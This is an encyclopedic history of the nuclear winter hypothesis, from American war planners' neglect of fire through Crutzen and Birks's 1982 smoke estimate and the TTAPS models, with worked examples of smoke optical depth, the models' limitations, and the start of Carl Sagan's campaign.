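# Nuclear winter and the entry of atmospheric scientists into nuclear strategy

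## Who judged the effects of nuclear war before 1982, and the basic physics

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Five atmospheric and planetary scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, published the term and the first temperature estimates in 1983, in a *Science* paper soon known by their initials, TTAPS. They estimated that the smoke could leave much of the Northern Hemisphere dark and cold for months, in neutral countries as well as in those at war. Sagan drew conclusions for nuclear strategy, and strategists, officials and physicists disputed both the calculation and his conclusions for the rest of the decade. Climate modellers returned to the subject in 2007. In their literature review, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and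 Proper (2024) call it potentially the most severe consequence of nuclear war and find that the science is still very uncertain.

Part of the quarrel was over whether atmospheric scientists had the standing to judge the effects of nuclear war. Their field had no settled place in American nuclear strategy in 1983. For nearly four decades, people outside it had decided which effects to consider, and they had left out smoke.

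### The people who planned for nuclear war

Civilian strategists reasoned about what nuclear weapons were for. Many worked at research institutes such as RAND, an Air Force contractor. Physicists at the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, designed the bombs, and military officers chose the targets. From 1960, a Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, under the general heading the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, combined the targets in one war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Presidents issued directives for the planning, but Eden (2006), a historian of the planners' damage calculations, argued in *Response to My Critics* that these left the military a great deal of autonomy.

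Because of secrecy, few people could discuss the effects of nuclear war. In 1957 Gerard Smith, a State Department adviser, wanted to correct Secretary of State John Foster Dulles on what megaton strikes would do to the Soviet Union, but he had to wait because others in the room lacked clearance for atomic information. Burr (2004) describes the episode in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified papers on the war plans.

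The nuclear winter dispute used the nuclear planners' vocabulary throughout. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the Senate by Congress's advisory Office of Technology Assessment, reports that American officials long described this threat as "assured destruction", the damage that US weapons could surely inflict even in the most unfavourable circumstances. A first strike aims to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined one during the Berlin crisis. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum on the proposal, describes a small surprise attack on Soviet intercontinental forces that would replace the war plan's opening attack.

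Counterforce targeting aims at military forces, and countervalue targeting at cities and industry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961) reported shortcomings in both a purely military target list and a purely urban-industrial one, and compared them with an "optimum mix". The distinction is less clear in practice. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that an attack on bomber and submarine bases alone could devastate a few cities, among them Charleston and Little Rock. Planners gave this little attention. Eden recounts a briefing on the war plan at which someone asked how many people it would kill. The officer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations", and went on with the slides.

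### What the damage estimates counted, and why fire dropped out

The blast wave carries about half the energy of a nuclear explosion, and heat radiation carries about 35 percent. The rest is nuclear radiation, with 5 percent of the total energy released promptly and 10 percent released later by the radioactive debris that comes down as fallout. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) gives these figures.

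Official estimates covered the same effects. The Office of Technology Assessment summarised the secret studies that the Defense Department, the arms control agency and the intelligence services still regarded as valid in 1979. The analysts asked how many people the explosions and fallout would kill or injure, which areas blast and fallout would reach, and what fire might do. All the studies assumed a Soviet first strike and a single American reply. Estimates of American deaths ranged from 35 to 77 percent of the population for an attack on military and economic targets with no evacuation, and from 1 to 10 percent for an attack on missile silos alone. Much of the spread came from assumptions about fallout shelters and how many bombs would burst at ground level. According to the summary, analysts had not yet "properly formulated" the question of whether the survivors could rebuild a country.

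Fire was on the list of questions, but war planners did not rely on it, because they wanted damage they could guarantee. Blast depends mainly on the size of the bomb, the height of the burst and the distance, and by the early 1950s Air Force analysts could predict fairly well which structures a given pressure would wreck. Fire damage was harder to predict because it depends on the weather and on how people build and furnish their houses. According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, a short history from 1985, strategists argued into the early 1960s over whether to treat blast or fire as the main means of destruction, and settled on blast because every explosion was certain to produce it.

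The focus on blast then reinforced itself. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, engineers made the wooden house they meant to photograph highly fire-resistant so that flames would not spoil the blast measurements. Yet Burr's documents show that officials knew the method left out fire. In 1952 RAND analysts had written that a five-megaton bomb on a city must be expected to start a firestorm (a mass fire that draws in wind from all sides) out to four miles. When the first SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, appeared in 1960, the White House science adviser George Kistiakowsky complained to President Eisenhower that the planners had used blast as their only measure of damage. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, thought it "certain that there will be many firestorms", and Defense Secretary Thomas Gates suspected that leaving out fire made the plan call for too many weapons. In June 1961 the planning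 staff answered that firestorms "may or may not occur", and the method stayed in use.

Historians and physicists disagree about why planners left fire out of their damage predictions. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Eden argues that the Air Force framed its problem around precision bombing, and so learned to predict blast but never developed the same skill for fire. Zimmerman (2005), reviewing the book in *Physics Today*, read it as a charge of conspiracy and rejected it, arguing that planners had no reliable way to compute mass fires until the 1980s and that Eden had found ordinary bureaucratic inertia. That is closer to Eden's own thesis than Zimmerman acknowledged, since she describes organisational routine and found no sign that squeamishness or fear of public disgust influenced the planners. They still disagree about whether anyone could have produced a usable method earlier. Harold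 Brode and Richard Small, physicists under contract to the Defense Nuclear Agency, argued in June 1983 that fire damage could be predicted about as reliably as blast damage.

Leaving fire out was the cautious choice for a targeting officer, because any fire would add to the damage already promised. It was the wrong choice for estimating how much smoke a war would make, since that depends on how much burns. The best public account before 1982, by the Office of Technology Assessment, gave a page to fires but did not discuss there what the smoke might do to sunlight. It estimated that about one building in ten would burn seriously where the blast reached 5 pounds per square inch. It said that mass fires had been studied intensely but that there was "no basis" for estimating their probability. Some experts doubted that American or Soviet cities could sustain a firestorm. They put the necessary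 fuel loading, the mass of burnable material per unit of ground, at 8 pounds per square foot (39 kg/m²), compared with 2 in a typical American suburb and 32 in wartime Hamburg.

### Fallout and ozone

Meteorologists had been studying nuclear weapons since the 1940s, mostly in secret and in a supporting role. *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017), by the historian Jill Lepore, dates Project Gabriel, the US Weather Bureau's classified study of weapons and weather, to 1949. Researchers at the time considered using fallout as the standard measure of a bomb's force, but rejected it because it depended too much on the weather. They chose blast radius instead, much as the targeting staff later did.

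Fallout also gave atmospheric scientists a long-wanted way to trace winds across the whole planet. Radioactive particles are easy to identify, so the network built to monitor them could do what earlier only a rare event such as the Krakatau eruption of 1883 had allowed, as the MIT Press Reader's *The Nuclear Fallout Maps That Revealed a Contaminated Planet* explains. In the late 1950s this knowledge conflicted with official reassurances. Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission maintained that fallout from hydrogen bombs settled evenly over the globe, and that it stayed in the stratosphere long enough for much of the radioactivity to decay. Lester Machta, a meteorologist at the government's own Weather Bureau, disputed both claims, which bore directly on public safety, and his view prevailed.

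The public argument went less smoothly. A hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 had exposed the people of Rongelap, an atoll more than 150 km downwind, to serious doses of radiation. The chemist Linus Pauling warned that even tiny doses, spread over the human population, would cause millions of cancers and birth defects. The weapons physicist Edward Teller held that the harm at such levels was negligible. The scientific question has never been fully settled. According to the historian of physics Spencer Weart, both men thought the larger issue was how to prevent a nuclear war. The campaign against testing helped bring about the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, but scientists lost some of their reputation for neutrality. The left came to despise Teller's side as tools of militarists, and the right despised Pauling's as dupes of the Communists. Weart concludes more generally that scientists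 could advise governments privately or appeal to the public, but got into trouble when they tried to do both.

Ozone was the next warning, and it came out of a dispute about aircraft. While assessing what fleets of supersonic airliners would do to the stratosphere, scientists realised that nuclear fireballs would put the same pollutant there. A fireball heats air so fiercely that nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide, up to 5,000 tons of it per megaton by an estimate in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. A war of 10,000 megatons would therefore make as much as 50 million tons. Nitric oxide destroys ozone without being used up:

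NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂, and then NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second step restores the nitric oxide, which then reacts with another ozone molecule. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so a large loss would injure people, crops and animals far from any target.

The arms control agency asked the National Academy of Sciences in April 1974 to study the effects of nuclear war. The Academy's 1975 report put the possible loss of ozone in the Northern Hemisphere at 30 to 70 percent. It also judged that dust from 10,000 megatons of surface explosions would probably cool the climate no more than the eruption of Krakatau had. According to a summary by the Office of Technology Assessment, the report found that wider, irreversible ecological damage was possible, but that nobody understood the processes well enough to estimate its probability or size.

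Four years later the ozone warning had lost much of its force. Better laboratory chemistry had led chemists to revise their models, and both superpowers were replacing very large warheads with clusters of smaller ones, whose clouds do not rise as high. The Office of Technology Assessment now thought serious depletion unlikely unless a thousand or more explosions of well over a megaton, or bursts at high altitude, carried nitrogen oxides above about 24 km, though it did not rule it out. A government agency had commissioned work from atmospheric scientists and listened to their answer, but much of that answer no longer held. Paul Crutzen, whose work on ozone had helped to start the aircraft controversy, would return to nuclear war with John Birks in 1982, this time to study smoke.

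A few people in the strategic community had already written about the environmental effects of nuclear war, including Robert Ayres at the Hudson Institute in 1965 and E. S. Batten at RAND in 1966. *Nuclear winter*, Levi and Rothman's 1985 review for physicists, notes that such studies "loosely mentioned" smoke as a threat to climate. Ayres thought very severe effects were possible but, according to the National Academies' history, could not assemble the data to make a convincing case.

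### Smoke, sunlight and height

The lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, reaches up to roughly 13 km in northern middle latitudes. Sunlight warms the ground, the ground warms the air above it, and the warm air rises, cools and loses water as rain, which carries smoke down. In the stratosphere, the layer above, ozone absorbs ultraviolet sunlight, so the air grows warmer with height. Because the warmer air is on top, the stratosphere does not overturn, and it has almost no rain clouds. Levi and Rothman put the lifetime of soot at a few days to a week in the lower troposphere and one to two weeks in the upper troposphere. Fine particles in the stratosphere can stay there for over a year.

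Soot, the dark part of smoke, strongly absorbs visible sunlight but lets through most infrared radiation, which is how the ground loses heat. Sunlight therefore heats the smoke and the air around it, while the ground below receives less light and keeps losing heat. Physicists call this an inverse greenhouse effect. Water clouds also reduce the sunlight reaching the ground, but they partly offset the loss by sending infrared back down. Dust mostly scatters sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground.

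Levi and Rothman show why the smoke's height matters with a deliberately crude model consisting of the ground, a layer of greenhouse gases and a layer of smoke. Sunlight arrives at an average of 340 watts per square metre.

- With no smoke, the atmosphere reflects 30 percent and the ground absorbs 238 watts. The greenhouse gases radiate another 238 down to it. To shed 476 watts the ground must be at 303 kelvin, or 30 °C.
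- With smoke above the gases, the smoke absorbs all 340 watts and radiates half of that to space. The ground ends up with 170 watts and a temperature of 234 kelvin, or −39 °C.
- With smoke below the gases, the ground receives 119 watts from the smoke and 238 from the gases. It cools only to 282 kelvin, or 9 °C.

The model has no winds or oceans, and its smoke blocks all sunlight, so its results are not forecasts. A thin, low layer of real smoke might even warm the ground slightly.

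Optical depth (τ) measures how strongly a layer blocks light. With the sun overhead, a fraction e^(−τ) of the direct beam gets through: 37 percent at a depth of 1, 14 percent at 2 and less than 1 percent at 5. When the sun is lower, its light passes through more smoke and less of it reaches the ground. Optical depth equals the mass of smoke above each square metre multiplied by the area of light that each gram blocks. *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter of a 1985 National Academies report, uses an area of 5.5 square metres per gram. At that value, an even layer with an optical depth of 2 between 30 and 70 degrees north, a belt of about 112 million square kilometres, would need about 41 teragrams of smoke (a teragram, Tg, is a million tonnes).

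At an optical depth of 2, smoke already blocks most of the sunlight, so adding more darkens the ground only a little. The panel found that the darkening and cooling decrease quickly as the amount of smoke falls below about 40 to 50 Tg. An error of a factor of two in the amount of smoke therefore affects the initial cooling much more at 40 Tg than at 200 Tg.

### From the war to the harvest

Every estimate of nuclear winter depends on the same sequence of causes. A war scenario specifies which weapons explode over which targets. The explosions start fires, which send smoke to some height. How far the smoke spreads and how long it lasts determine the change in climate, which determines what farmers can grow. Scouras and colleagues divide the physical steps in much the same way but don't cover food production. They warn that many studies leave out details of the scenario or begin with an assumed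 quantity of smoke, which makes their results hard to compare.

The mass of smoke left in the air is the product of four numbers: the area burned, the fuel burned per unit of area, the share of that fuel that becomes smoke, and the share of the smoke that is not washed out by rain the fire itself may cause. If 100 square kilometres of a city burn, consuming 20 kg of fuel per square metre, the fire burns 2 million tonnes of fuel. If 3 percent of that becomes smoke and rain removes half the smoke, 30,000 tonnes remain, or 0.03 Tg. It would take well over a thousand such fires to reach the 41 Tg above. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, halving each of them would reduce the total by a factor of 16.

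The height smoke reaches is harder to estimate. Levi and Rothman estimated that plumes from ordinary city fires might rise 1 to 7 km, while the one over Hamburg in 1943 reached an estimated 13 km. Dark smoke can also keep rising after the fire is out, as sunlight warms it and the air around it, a process known as self-lofting. As for food, the Academy had observed in 1975 that it would not take a very large disturbance to cut production severely, and that much of the world's farming expertise might be lost in the war. It was considering ozone and dust, and nobody had yet quantified the smoke.

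## The smoke calculations of 1982 and 1983

The first estimate of the smoke came from another request to study ozone. In 1981 the editor of *Ambio*, an environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, asked Paul Crutzen to write for a special issue on nuclear war. Crutzen, who ran a research division at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, was to update the predictions of how much ozone the nitrogen oxides from the fireballs would destroy. John Birks of the University of Colorado, who had helped write an earlier study of that question, was on sabbatical in Mainz and joined him. Crutzen describes the commission in *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016), a volume of his writings that also reprints his paper with Birks, *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon* (1982).

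*Ambio* gave all its contributors the same war scenario. The war begins on a weekday in early June 1985, and the two sides explode 14,741 warheads with a total yield of 5,742 megatons, nearly all in the Northern Hemisphere. Few of the warheads are larger than a megaton, so most of the nitrogen oxides stay below the ozone layer, and Crutzen and Birks found no significant loss of stratospheric ozone. They also ran an older scenario of 10,000 megatons, half of it in ten-megaton bombs. For that war, their model showed a loss of about 65 percent of the ozone between 45 degrees north and the pole within 50 days. The Academy's 1975 warning was therefore still right for the war it had assumed.

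Crutzen had also studied burning forests. In the summer of 1978, he and his colleagues were driving back to Boulder, Colorado, after measuring gases from cattle feedlots when they saw a large forest fire in the mountains and collected air from its plume. They used those samples to make the first estimates of worldwide emissions of several gases from burning vegetation, and expeditions to Brazil followed. Crutzen later attributed his part in the nuclear winter studies to his interests in both nitrogen oxides and burning forests. According to Weart's history *The Discovery of Global Warming*, he also reread the Academy's report and worried that its panel had concentrated on dust and had not fully accounted for smoke.

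### A million square kilometres of forest

Crutzen and Birks assumed, as a working hypothesis, that one million square kilometres of forest would burn, roughly the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden together. This was about twenty times the area that wildfires burned in a year, and 4 percent of the world's temperate and boreal forest. They thought the figure was probably too low. To support it, they cited an estimate, attributed to the US Forest Service, that an attack of about 1,500 megatons on the United States alone would burn between 0.4 and 6 million square kilometres of land. This fifteenfold range is weak support for any particular number, but it shows that their figure was not excessive by the standards of the time.

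Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated the smoke from forest fires in two ways. A square metre of forest holds about 22 kg of dry plant matter, and a wildfire typically burns a quarter of it. At 75 kg of particles for each tonne burned, fires across a million square kilometres would produce about 400 Tg of smoke. Scaling up a published figure for the smoke from American wildfires gave 200 Tg, so they reported a range of 200 to 400 Tg.

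Crutzen and Birks expected the fires to last two months and the particles to stay up for five to ten days, so only part of the smoke, about 17 to 67 Tg, would be in the air at any one time. Spread over half of the Northern Hemisphere, this comes to 0.1 to 0.5 grams above each square metre of ground. They assumed each gram would block 4 to 9 square metres of light, and concluded that noon sunlight in summer would fall by a factor of 2 to 150.

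The range is so wide because the fraction of sunlight that gets through falls exponentially with the amount of smoke. A fivefold range in the amount of smoke and a twofold range in its blocking power produce a 75-fold range in sunlight. Forest fires had already caused a darkening similar to the mild end of the range. In September 1950, smoke from more than a hundred fires in Alberta and British Columbia spread across eastern North America and halved the sunlight measured in Washington on two cloudless days. Nothing in recorded history matched the severe end, so Crutzen and Birks used research on what might have killed the dinosaurs to argue that a hundredfold darkening would kill most of the plankton in more than half of the northern oceans.

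Cities later dominated the debate, but they hardly entered Crutzen and Birks's calculation. Crutzen and Birks estimated that the world kept about 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon in stored fossil fuel, much of which would burn, and that it might produce as much smoke as the forests. They thought urban and industrial fires could be "enormously important", but left them out because they lacked the information to treat them quantitatively. Two years later, in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984) went through the fuels in cities, industry, farmland, forest and grassland and found that the fires could produce more than 100 Tg of black smoke. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one for forest smoke, because Crutzen and Birks had taken only a quarter of forest smoke to be soot and more than half to be tar.

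"Twilight at Noon," the 1982 paper, gave more attention to oil and gas wells. It calculated that fewer than 230 warheads of 300 kilotons could uncap every well in the Groningen field in the Netherlands, which then supplied 38 percent of Western Europe's natural gas. Burning wells and forests would release nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, the ingredients of smog. Once the smoke thinned and sunlight returned, these gases would react to form ozone near the ground, where it is toxic. In the model, ozone reached up to 160 parts per billion over much of the hemisphere, against a normal level of about 30. Measurable damage to sensitive crops begins somewhere between 50 and 100 parts per billion.

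Crutzen and Birks concluded that the darkness and smog would almost end farming in the Northern Hemisphere if the war came in the growing season, and that many survivors of the explosions would probably starve. They did not calculate a temperature, and wrote, "Regarding possible climatic effects, little can be said with confidence." They expected important changes in temperature on land but did not predict whether it would warm or cool, since the added ozone and methane might warm the surface while the smoke altered the heat balance in ways they had not worked out. They thought a lasting change in climate unlikely, because Krakatau had put a comparable quantity of particles into the air in 1883 and had affected temperatures for only a few years. But they noted that smoke and volcanic particles have different properties, and suggested that climate modellers take up the problem.

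In a passage they called speculative, they also described what researchers now call self-lofting. Sunlight might heat the dark layer enough to create winds that would carry much of the smoke into the stratosphere.

Later accounts overstated the cooling in the 1982 paper. In his autobiography, Crutzen recalled the conclusion as darkness and "strong cooling of the earth's continents", and according to Weart, he concluded that a war could bring a "frozen twilight". The paper did predict twilight, and famine from the lack of light, but another group added the prediction of cold.

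### Dust on Mars, volcanoes and the dinosaurs

The five TTAPS scientists came to study nuclear war through their work on dust. In late 1971 the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a storm that had covered the whole planet. The airborne dust absorbed sunlight and warmed the atmosphere, while the ground beneath was unusually cold. Sagan recalled in his 1983 magazine article *The Nuclear Winter* that it was possible to calculate accurately from the amount of dust how cool the Martian surface should have been.

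Sagan then wanted to apply the method to the Earth with James Pollack and Brian Toon of NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Toon had been Sagan's doctoral student at Cornell. A large volcanic eruption throws fine particles high into the atmosphere, where they reflect sunlight. The group calculated how much the Earth should cool after an eruption, generally a fraction of a degree, and their results agreed well with recorded temperatures.

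The third problem was the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and raised enough dust to shut out the sun. Toon, Pollack, Thomas Ackerman, Richard Turco and others modelled such a cloud. They found that particles in a dense cloud collide and stick together, and that the larger clumps fall out faster. Adding more dust mostly speeds up the clumping, so even a huge cloud would clear in months, not the years Alvarez had first supposed. By 1982 the group had one computer model that followed particles in a hazy atmosphere as they grew and fell, and another that calculated the haze's effect on temperature.

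These earlier successes tested the method, but each covered only part of the new problem. Volcanic eruptions provided a test on Earth, but their effect was less than one degree, while the nuclear calculation would produce a drop of more than thirty. Mars provided one with a thick layer of dust, but on a planet with no oceans. Nobody had observed the asteroid's cloud.

Turco gave the group closer ties to the nuclear weapons community than its reputation suggests. He worked for R&D Associates, a California defence contractor, and had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years. He had also co-written one of the ozone studies that Crutzen and Birks used to check their own results. The group was already reassessing the Academy's 1975 conclusions about dust when it heard about the work on smoke, and it expanded its study to include smoke. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest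 a nuclear winter* credits Turco with the phrase "nuclear winter". The five circulated a draft in the spring of 1983 and published in *Science* that December, after Sagan had taken the findings to the public.

### From warheads to smoke

The TTAPS paper describes three models that run in sequence. The first lists the explosions and calculates how much smoke and dust each sends up, and how high. The second tracks the particles as they spread, collide, fall and wash out of the air. The third calculates the light and heat at each altitude.

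The group ran a range of wars from 100 to 25,000 megatons. The baseline was an exchange of 5,000 megatons, close to *Ambio*'s. Three of the cases show how much depended on the targets:

| Scenario | Yield | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | Effect on average land temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline exchange | 5,000 Mt | 10,400 | 20% | Falls to about −23 °C |
| City attack | 100 Mt | 1,000 | 100% | Falls to about −23 °C |
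| Counterforce attack | 3,000 Mt | 2,150 | None | Falls by 5 to 10 °C |

In the baseline, 1,000 megatons fall on urban and industrial targets and burn about 240,000 square kilometres of built-up land. The group assumed that these fires would consume an average of 19 kg of material per square metre and that 2.7 percent of it would become lasting smoke, for a total of about 123 Tg. Wildfires burn another 500,000 square kilometres, half of what Crutzen and Birks had assumed. With 5 kg burned per square metre and a smoke yield of a little over 3 percent, they add about 80 Tg. Smaller contributions bring the total to about 225 Tg.

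That total is within the 1982 paper's range of 200 to 400 Tg, but the agreement is partly accidental. TTAPS cut the forest smoke to less than half the lower estimate and added smoke from cities, which Crutzen and Birks had left out. Urban smoke is also darker, because burning oil, plastics, asphalt and similar materials produces more soot than burning wood.

None of the four factors rested on good measurements of burning cities. *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust*, a chapter of the 1986 volume by Pittock and colleagues, notes that quantitative information from mass fires was largely lacking, despite the city fires of the Second World War, including the two that followed the atomic bombs. Fuel loading varied from place to place, as would the weather on the day of an attack. The chapter also lists the choice of targets as a difficulty, since the total amount of smoke depends on how many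 cities and fuel depots the planners decide to hit.

Dust was easier to estimate, because the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded bombs on the ground and watched the clouds. A bomb that bursts at the surface digs a crater and lifts soil with the fireball. Surface bursts make up 57 percent of the baseline's yield, and TTAPS calculated that they would raise about 960 Tg of dust, four times the mass of the smoke, with most of it reaching the stratosphere. Much less than a tenth of the dust is particles under a micrometre in radius, which stay up for a long time and block the most light per gram. Dust is also pale, so it absorbs less sunlight than smoke. In the calculations, smoke causes sudden, deep cooling, and stratospheric dust causes shallower cooling that lasts for a year or more.

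A fresh smoke particle is typically about a tenth of a micrometre wide, too light to fall quickly. When particles collide they merge, so their number drops while their total mass stays the same. Once they are about as large as the wavelength of visible light, further growth makes them block less light for the same mass, because the material at the front of a large particle shades the material in the middle. When eight equal spheres merge into one, the radius doubles but the total cross-section halves. The model combined this growth with settling and removal by rain.

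### From smoke to darkness

For M grams of smoke spread over A square metres, with each gram blocking k square metres of light, the optical depth is

τ = kM/A

and the share of direct overhead light that gets through is again e^(−τ). The numbers that follow are an illustration of the formula and not results from the TTAPS paper. They use k = 5 m²/g, which lies within the range that Crutzen and Birks used.

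- **150 Tg over the Northern Hemisphere.** The mass is 1.5 × 10¹⁴ g and the area 2.55 × 10¹⁴ m², so there are 0.59 grams above each square metre. The optical depth is about 2.9, and about 5 percent of the direct sunlight gets through.
- **5 Tg over the whole globe.** The mass is 5 × 10¹² g and the area 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m², or about 0.01 grams per square metre. The optical depth is about 0.05, and about 5 percent of the direct sunlight is lost.

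The first case lets through the same fraction of light that the second blocks, although the masses differ only by a factor of 30. By the same formula, the TTAPS baseline of 225 Tg would give an optical depth of 4.4 and let through a little over 1 percent of the direct light. Particle growth would change these results substantially. If the particles in the first case grew until each gram blocked only half as much light, the optical depth would drop to about 1.5 and 23 percent of the light would get through.

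The formula overstates the darkness by leaving out scattered light that still reaches the ground, an omission that matters more for dust and pale forest smoke than for soot. But it understates the darkness by assuming that the sun is overhead, which it seldom is. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light crosses twice as much smoke, and in the first case only 0.3 percent of the beam would reach the ground.

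TTAPS calculated the scattered light as well as the direct beam, and averaged over day and night. The group expected the smoke to spread around the hemisphere in one to two weeks. It found that average light levels could then fall to a few percent of normal in many of the wars of several thousand megatons. In the attack on cities with only 100 megatons, the average optical depth stayed above 2 for weeks.

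That last result drew much attention because it suggested that a small part of either arsenal could cause a nuclear winter. It depended on assumptions about fuel, which can be roughly reconstructed. With k at 5, an optical depth of 2 over the hemisphere takes about 100 Tg of smoke. TTAPS estimated that a 100-kiloton airburst burns about 50 square kilometres, so a thousand of them could burn at most 50,000. If 3 percent of the fuel became lasting smoke, about 68 kg of fuel would have to burn on each square metre. This is seven times the fuel loading that the Office of Technology Assessment gave for a typical American suburb, and less than half of what it gave for wartime Hamburg. The group reached such amounts by aiming the bombs at city centres, for which it assumed 100 to 400 kg per square metre. If modern centres hold much less than that, or if rubble smothers much of it, the 100-megaton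 war does not produce a nuclear winter. This objection is weaker against the baseline because its fires cover far more ground.

### From darkness to cold

The third model was one-dimensional, representing the atmosphere as a single column of layered air above one kind of surface. For each layer, it calculated the temperature change from the sunlight absorbed and the infrared radiation gained and lost. Where the air below became too warm relative to the air above, the model mixed the two, as rising currents do in the real atmosphere. It then moved forward in time and repeated the calculation with the remaining smoke and dust.

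Thick smoke leaves warm air above cold, as in the stratosphere, so air does not rise to carry heat or moisture upwards. Land cools quickly because only a thin layer of soil exchanges heat. In the baseline case, the average land temperature drops from about 13 °C to −23 °C in three weeks and stays below freezing for months. In the 100-megaton case, it reaches nearly the same minimum but recovers sooner, after about two months below freezing, because there is no dust to prolong the cooling and the last thin soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air.

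Total megatonnage, the figure by which people usually compared arsenals, turned out to be a poor guide to the climatic effect. The 5,000-megaton war and the 100-megaton city attack cool the land by nearly the same amount because both pass the optical depth of about 2, beyond which more smoke adds little darkness. A 3,000-megaton counterforce war has thirty times the explosive power of the city attack but cools the land far less, because in the model it raises dust but burns no cities.

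### What a single column of air leaves out

The TTAPS group's model left out coasts, winds and seasons. The group stated that the model could give only averages over place, time of day and season, that it could not forecast local or short-term effects, and that the results were "necessarily imprecise". It called them first-order estimates, meaning that they should be roughly the right size. The omissions do not all bias the results in the same direction.

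The largest omission was the oceans, and it was the only one for which the group supplied a correction. The figure of −23 °C was calculated for a planet made entirely of land. Sea water stores so much heat, and mixes it so well, that when the group put an ocean at the bottom of the column, the air above it cooled by no more than about 3 °C. On the Earth, winds off the sea would warm the continents, and the group estimated that the cooling might be about 30 percent smaller in the interiors and 70 percent smaller along the coasts. Applied to the baseline's drop of 36 °C, these estimates give about −12 °C in the interiors and 2 °C on the coasts. They imply that the average temperature on many coasts would have stayed above freezing, but the abstract gave the uncorrected range of −15 to −25 °C.

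The model spread its smoke evenly over one hemisphere and did not let the altered heating change the winds that carry smoke and heat. The group expected the winds to change, and suggested that the sharp contrast between heated, smoky air and clear air could drive smoke and radioactivity across the equator much faster than usual. This would thin the smoke over the Northern Hemisphere and moderate the cold there, but it would also bring some of the smoke to southern countries that the model had treated as free of it.

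The cooling depends on the season because smoke can only block sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground. In a northern January there is little sunlight to block, so using the annual average exaggerates the additional cooling. The temperature drop is larger in July, though it starts from warmer ground. Crutzen and Birks had also noted that perhaps half as much forest would burn in winter, but that the smoke would darken the day more because the sun is low. According to the TTAPS abstract, the 100-megaton attack could bring freezing temperatures even in summer. This was an inference from the size of the average drop, since the model had no seasons. Summer cooling matters most for agriculture because a few freezing nights in the growing season can destroy a crop.

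Patchy smoke lets through more light than the same smoke spread evenly. Suppose the 150 Tg of the earlier example covers only half of the hemisphere. The optical depth there doubles to 5.9 and almost no direct light gets through, but the clear half receives all of its direct light, so the average is about 50 percent instead of 5. Assuming an even layer therefore exaggerates the average darkness, and the error is large in the first days, when thousands of plumes are still separate. People beneath a plume would for a time be worse off than the average. The group acknowledged this and advised caution about its results for the period when the smoke was spreading, but it expected winds and continuing fires to close most of the gaps within two weeks.

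It is hardest to say whether the assumption about rain made the smoke estimate too high or too low. A large fire creates its own cloud, which may rain out part of the smoke before it spreads. People reported black rain after the bombing of Hiroshima. TTAPS allowed for some early loss when it set the smoke yields, but nobody had measured how much smoke rain would remove from the plume of a burning city. If the true share was much higher than the group assumed, the calculation began with too much smoke.

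Once the smoke had escaped the plume, however, the model probably removed it too quickly, because it used rates based on the ordinary atmosphere. A layer of warm air over cold ground suppresses the rising currents that make rain, and Crutzen and Birks had already argued that the lower atmosphere would become very stable and hold its pollutants for longer. They also pointed out that each gram of burned wood releases up to 60 billion particles on which water can condense. When moisture is spread over so many particles, cloud droplets stay small and merge into raindrops more slowly.

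The single-column model could not simulate self-lofting either. It calculated how strongly the sun would heat the smoke but kept the smoke at the height where the scenario had placed it, mostly in the lowest several kilometres of the atmosphere. It therefore underestimated how long any smoke that rose into the stratosphere would last. Later three-dimensional models predicted less cooling over land and longer-lasting smoke.

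## Carl Sagan's campaign and his argument about strategy

Three of the five TTAPS scientists, Toon, Ackerman and Pollack, worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, where managers feared that a study of nuclear war would bring political trouble. In late 1982 Turco and Toon flew to Ithaca, New York, to ask Sagan for help with both the research and the objections inside NASA, a trip Morrison describes in *Carl Sagan*, a short biography of his former teacher. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, the Ames director, Clarence Syvertson, was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration. Pollack telephoned Sagan, who got Syvertson to drop his objections.

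Sagan did fewer of the calculations than his later association with them suggests. The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors, wrote that Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper, though he knew the research well. The group needed his public standing. More than 400 million people eventually watched his television series *Cosmos*. He had also already taken a position on nuclear weapons when he helped write the arms-control passage of President Carter's farewell address.

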